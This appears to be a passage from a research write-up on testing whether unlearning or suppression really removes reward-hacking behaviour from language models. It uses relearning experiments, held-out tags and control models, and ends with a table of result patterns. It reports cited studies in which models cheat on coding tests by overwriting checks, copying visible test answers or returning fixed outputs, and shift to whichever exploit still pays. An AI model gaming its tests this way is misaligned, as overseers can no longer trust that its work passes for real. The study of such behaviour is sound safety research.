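Deeb and Roger report the original model's score on the birthdays only in bar charts. The charts' scales reach 90% or 100% for this dataset but 70% for pretrained facts, so the score was probably around 90% or higher. The exact score hardly affects the conclusion. With their control's 31.2% as the floor, an uncorrected rate of 35% becomes 3% if the original model scored 95%, and less than 6% even if it scored 100%.

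The correction matters much less when the recovery rate is high. For pretrained facts, the lowest recovery rate was 88%. If the original model scored 70% and the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing, the corrected rate is 81%, so most of the pretrained facts still came back.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity. It is the accuracy one model regains through relearning, divided by the accuracy regained by a model suppressed with a different method. A rate of 60% therefore shows that the first method resists relearning better than the second, but both may have left the knowledge in place.

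This version also needs a floor, because suppression can push a model's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, for example by making it answer with nonsense. A model that scored 10% would gain 15 points just by guessing again. The paper therefore treats any accuracy below 25% after suppression as 25%. This removes the false gain from guessing, but not the gain from what relearning itself teaches. If relearning lifts an untaught model from 25% to 31%, those six points still count as recovery, and only a control can reveal them.

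A corrected rate can be negative. *UNO* (2025) used 20 examples and 50 training updates to try to bring back a class of pictures that image generators had unlearned. Compared with a model retrained without that class, every unlearned model recovered it more strongly for celebrity faces and less strongly for handwritten digits.

A model can't lose more than everything it knew about a class, so the result for digits needs another explanation. Suppression may have made the class harder for the models to learn, in which case the retrained model's score is too high a baseline and could hide surviving knowledge of the class. The figures come from a single relearning run, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

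### When the detail does not return

If the suppressed model had also produced no tags in 100 exploits, the sample might have been too small to detect a surviving trace. If a trace makes the model write the tag in 10% of its exploits, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one tag, but a sample of 30 will contain none 4% of the time. If the trace produces the tag in only 2% of exploits, even a sample of 100 will contain none 13% of the time.

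In their deletion checks, Sommer and colleagues first set an acceptable rate of false accusations and then calculate how many queries would detect data that a company kept. An experimenter can plan a recovery test in the same way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag when the true rate is 2%, the test needs 149 exploits.

Those exploits have to be of the right type. Beigi and colleagues copied their coding model when it was cheating on about 40% of attempts, then continued its training with two of the three families of exploits blocked. The model was not told about the change, but its cheating shifted to whichever family still earned reward. If relearning similarly moved the running example's model from the equality trick to early exits, the tag would have no class to appear above. The experimenter should then report the tag result as missing data.

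**Relearning may have been too weak.** An experimenter who retaught the tags for 20 kinds of task can check this by testing the model on new tasks of the same kinds. If the model doesn't write those tags correctly, its failure on the other 20 kinds is uninformative.

Some training methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had been trained with one of these methods and recovered the information, but they attribute this to an extensive search over training settings. A single failed run at a standard learning rate would therefore be weak evidence that the information was removed, especially if the suppressed model learns everything slowly.

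**Suppression may have hidden each detail separately.** Relearning some details helps with the others only if the same change in the network was hiding them all. Deeb and Roger designed a test to challenge this condition. They used birthdays stored in the lower half of a network and trained the upper half to get those birthdays wrong while still giving other people's random birthdays correctly.

The model could not satisfy both demands by refusing to discuss birthdays in general, so it had to hide birthdays person by person. Hiding them took many attempts. It brought accuracy on the target birthdays close to an untaught model's, so they would have seemed gone in a behavioural test. But retraining on some of them restored most of the lost accuracy on the rest.

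This is good evidence that retraining can recover facts that were hidden individually in a model. However, all the facts were hidden in the same upper layers, so the result doesn't cover facts hidden in different parts of the network. Deeb and Roger also say it is unclear how well the result applies to knowledge hidden by ordinary training.

An experimenter can use the same construction to check a recovery test on tags. They copy the cheating model, freeze the lower half, and train the upper half to omit the tags. The original training may have stored the tags partly in the upper half, so the experimenter also has to plant them by training only the lower layers. If the planned relearning fails to restore the tags in the suppressed model, that failure is better evidence of removal when the same relearning does restore them in this copy, where they are known to be present, and means little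 when it doesn't.

**The test may lack the right cue.** Khalifa and colleagues trained models with a sentence in the prompt that described the puzzle's loophole and how to use it. The models cheated nearly every time when the prompt included that sentence and almost never when it didn't. A test that used only ordinary prompts would have found almost no cheating, even though the models had fully learned to cheat. If the original cheating developed under a particular system prompt or file layout, some of the test tasks should use the same one.

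**The model may lose the tag but keep the disposition.** In that case it starts cheating again, perhaps very quickly, but in a different way or without its old details. The clearest example of a changed exploit comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose models went from overwriting the puzzle's check to copying visible test answers on HumanEval, although these models had not gone through suppression. In Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after the demonstrations and reached 17% only after reward training.

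There is strong evidence that a disposition carried over, but weaker evidence that the old technique disappeared. The researchers instructed their judge to look for copied test values and simple code that returned fixed answers. It wasn't looking for overwritten checks, so the figures don't show whether the models also used the old technique on the new problems.

Some wording may even have carried over from one exploit to another, possibly as a natural habit of the model. In one published answer to the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B added a comment saying that it would "override" the check. In a published answer to a HumanEval problem, it returned 1 for every input, under a comment about overriding the implementation. But the researchers picked both answers as illustrations, and "override" is an ordinary programming word, so only counting how often a never-trained model uses it could show whether the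 match is meaningful.

Suppressing one exploit may also weaken the disposition to cheat without removing it. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating on the puzzle during reward training, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% at the highest penalty, but that was still five times the starting rate. The penalty was applied while the model was learning to exploit the reward, so it may have prevented part of the habit from forming.

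A low rate of cheating can't distinguish these cases either. Honest training cut cheating by Beigi and colleagues' model to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits. When the researchers gave another copy of the cheating model random rewards, its cheating fell to between 4% and 7%, and its score for explaining the exploits fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, the level of an honestly trained model. Random rewards may have erased knowledge that correct rewards left in place, or they may have damaged the model's ability to answer such questions. Giving both copies the same relearning with a held-out tag would help to show which happened.

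### Result patterns and the controls that could overturn them

In the table, rates for details are conditional on the relevant exploit, and every model has had the same relearning unless marked otherwise.

| Result after relearning | Explanation it supports | Control that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The class name is about equally common in the suppressed and never-trained models | The base model's prior | More training runs of each kind show a consistent gap |
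| The class name is much more common in the suppressed model | Survival of a natural habit | A never-trained model with better-matched practice and suppression uses the name just as often |
| The random tag returns in the suppressed model and never appears in the never-trained one | Survival of the tag | A sibling planted with another tag also writes this one |
| The random tag appears in both models | Leakage through the relearning data or prompts | The never-trained model already wrote the tag before relearning |
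| The tag ranks first but the model never writes it | A surviving trace too weak to affect the output | The tag also ranks first in the never-trained model |
| Cheating returns faster than in the never-trained model, without the tag | A surviving disposition, with the tag erased or still hidden | A never-trained model with equal practice and the same suppression learns to cheat just as fast |
| The retaught tags return and the held-out tags do not | Removal of the held-out tags | The same relearning also fails in a copy known to contain hidden tags |
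| Neither the retaught nor the held-out tags return | Relearning too weak to test anything | Stronger relearning restores the retaught tags but still not the held-out ones |
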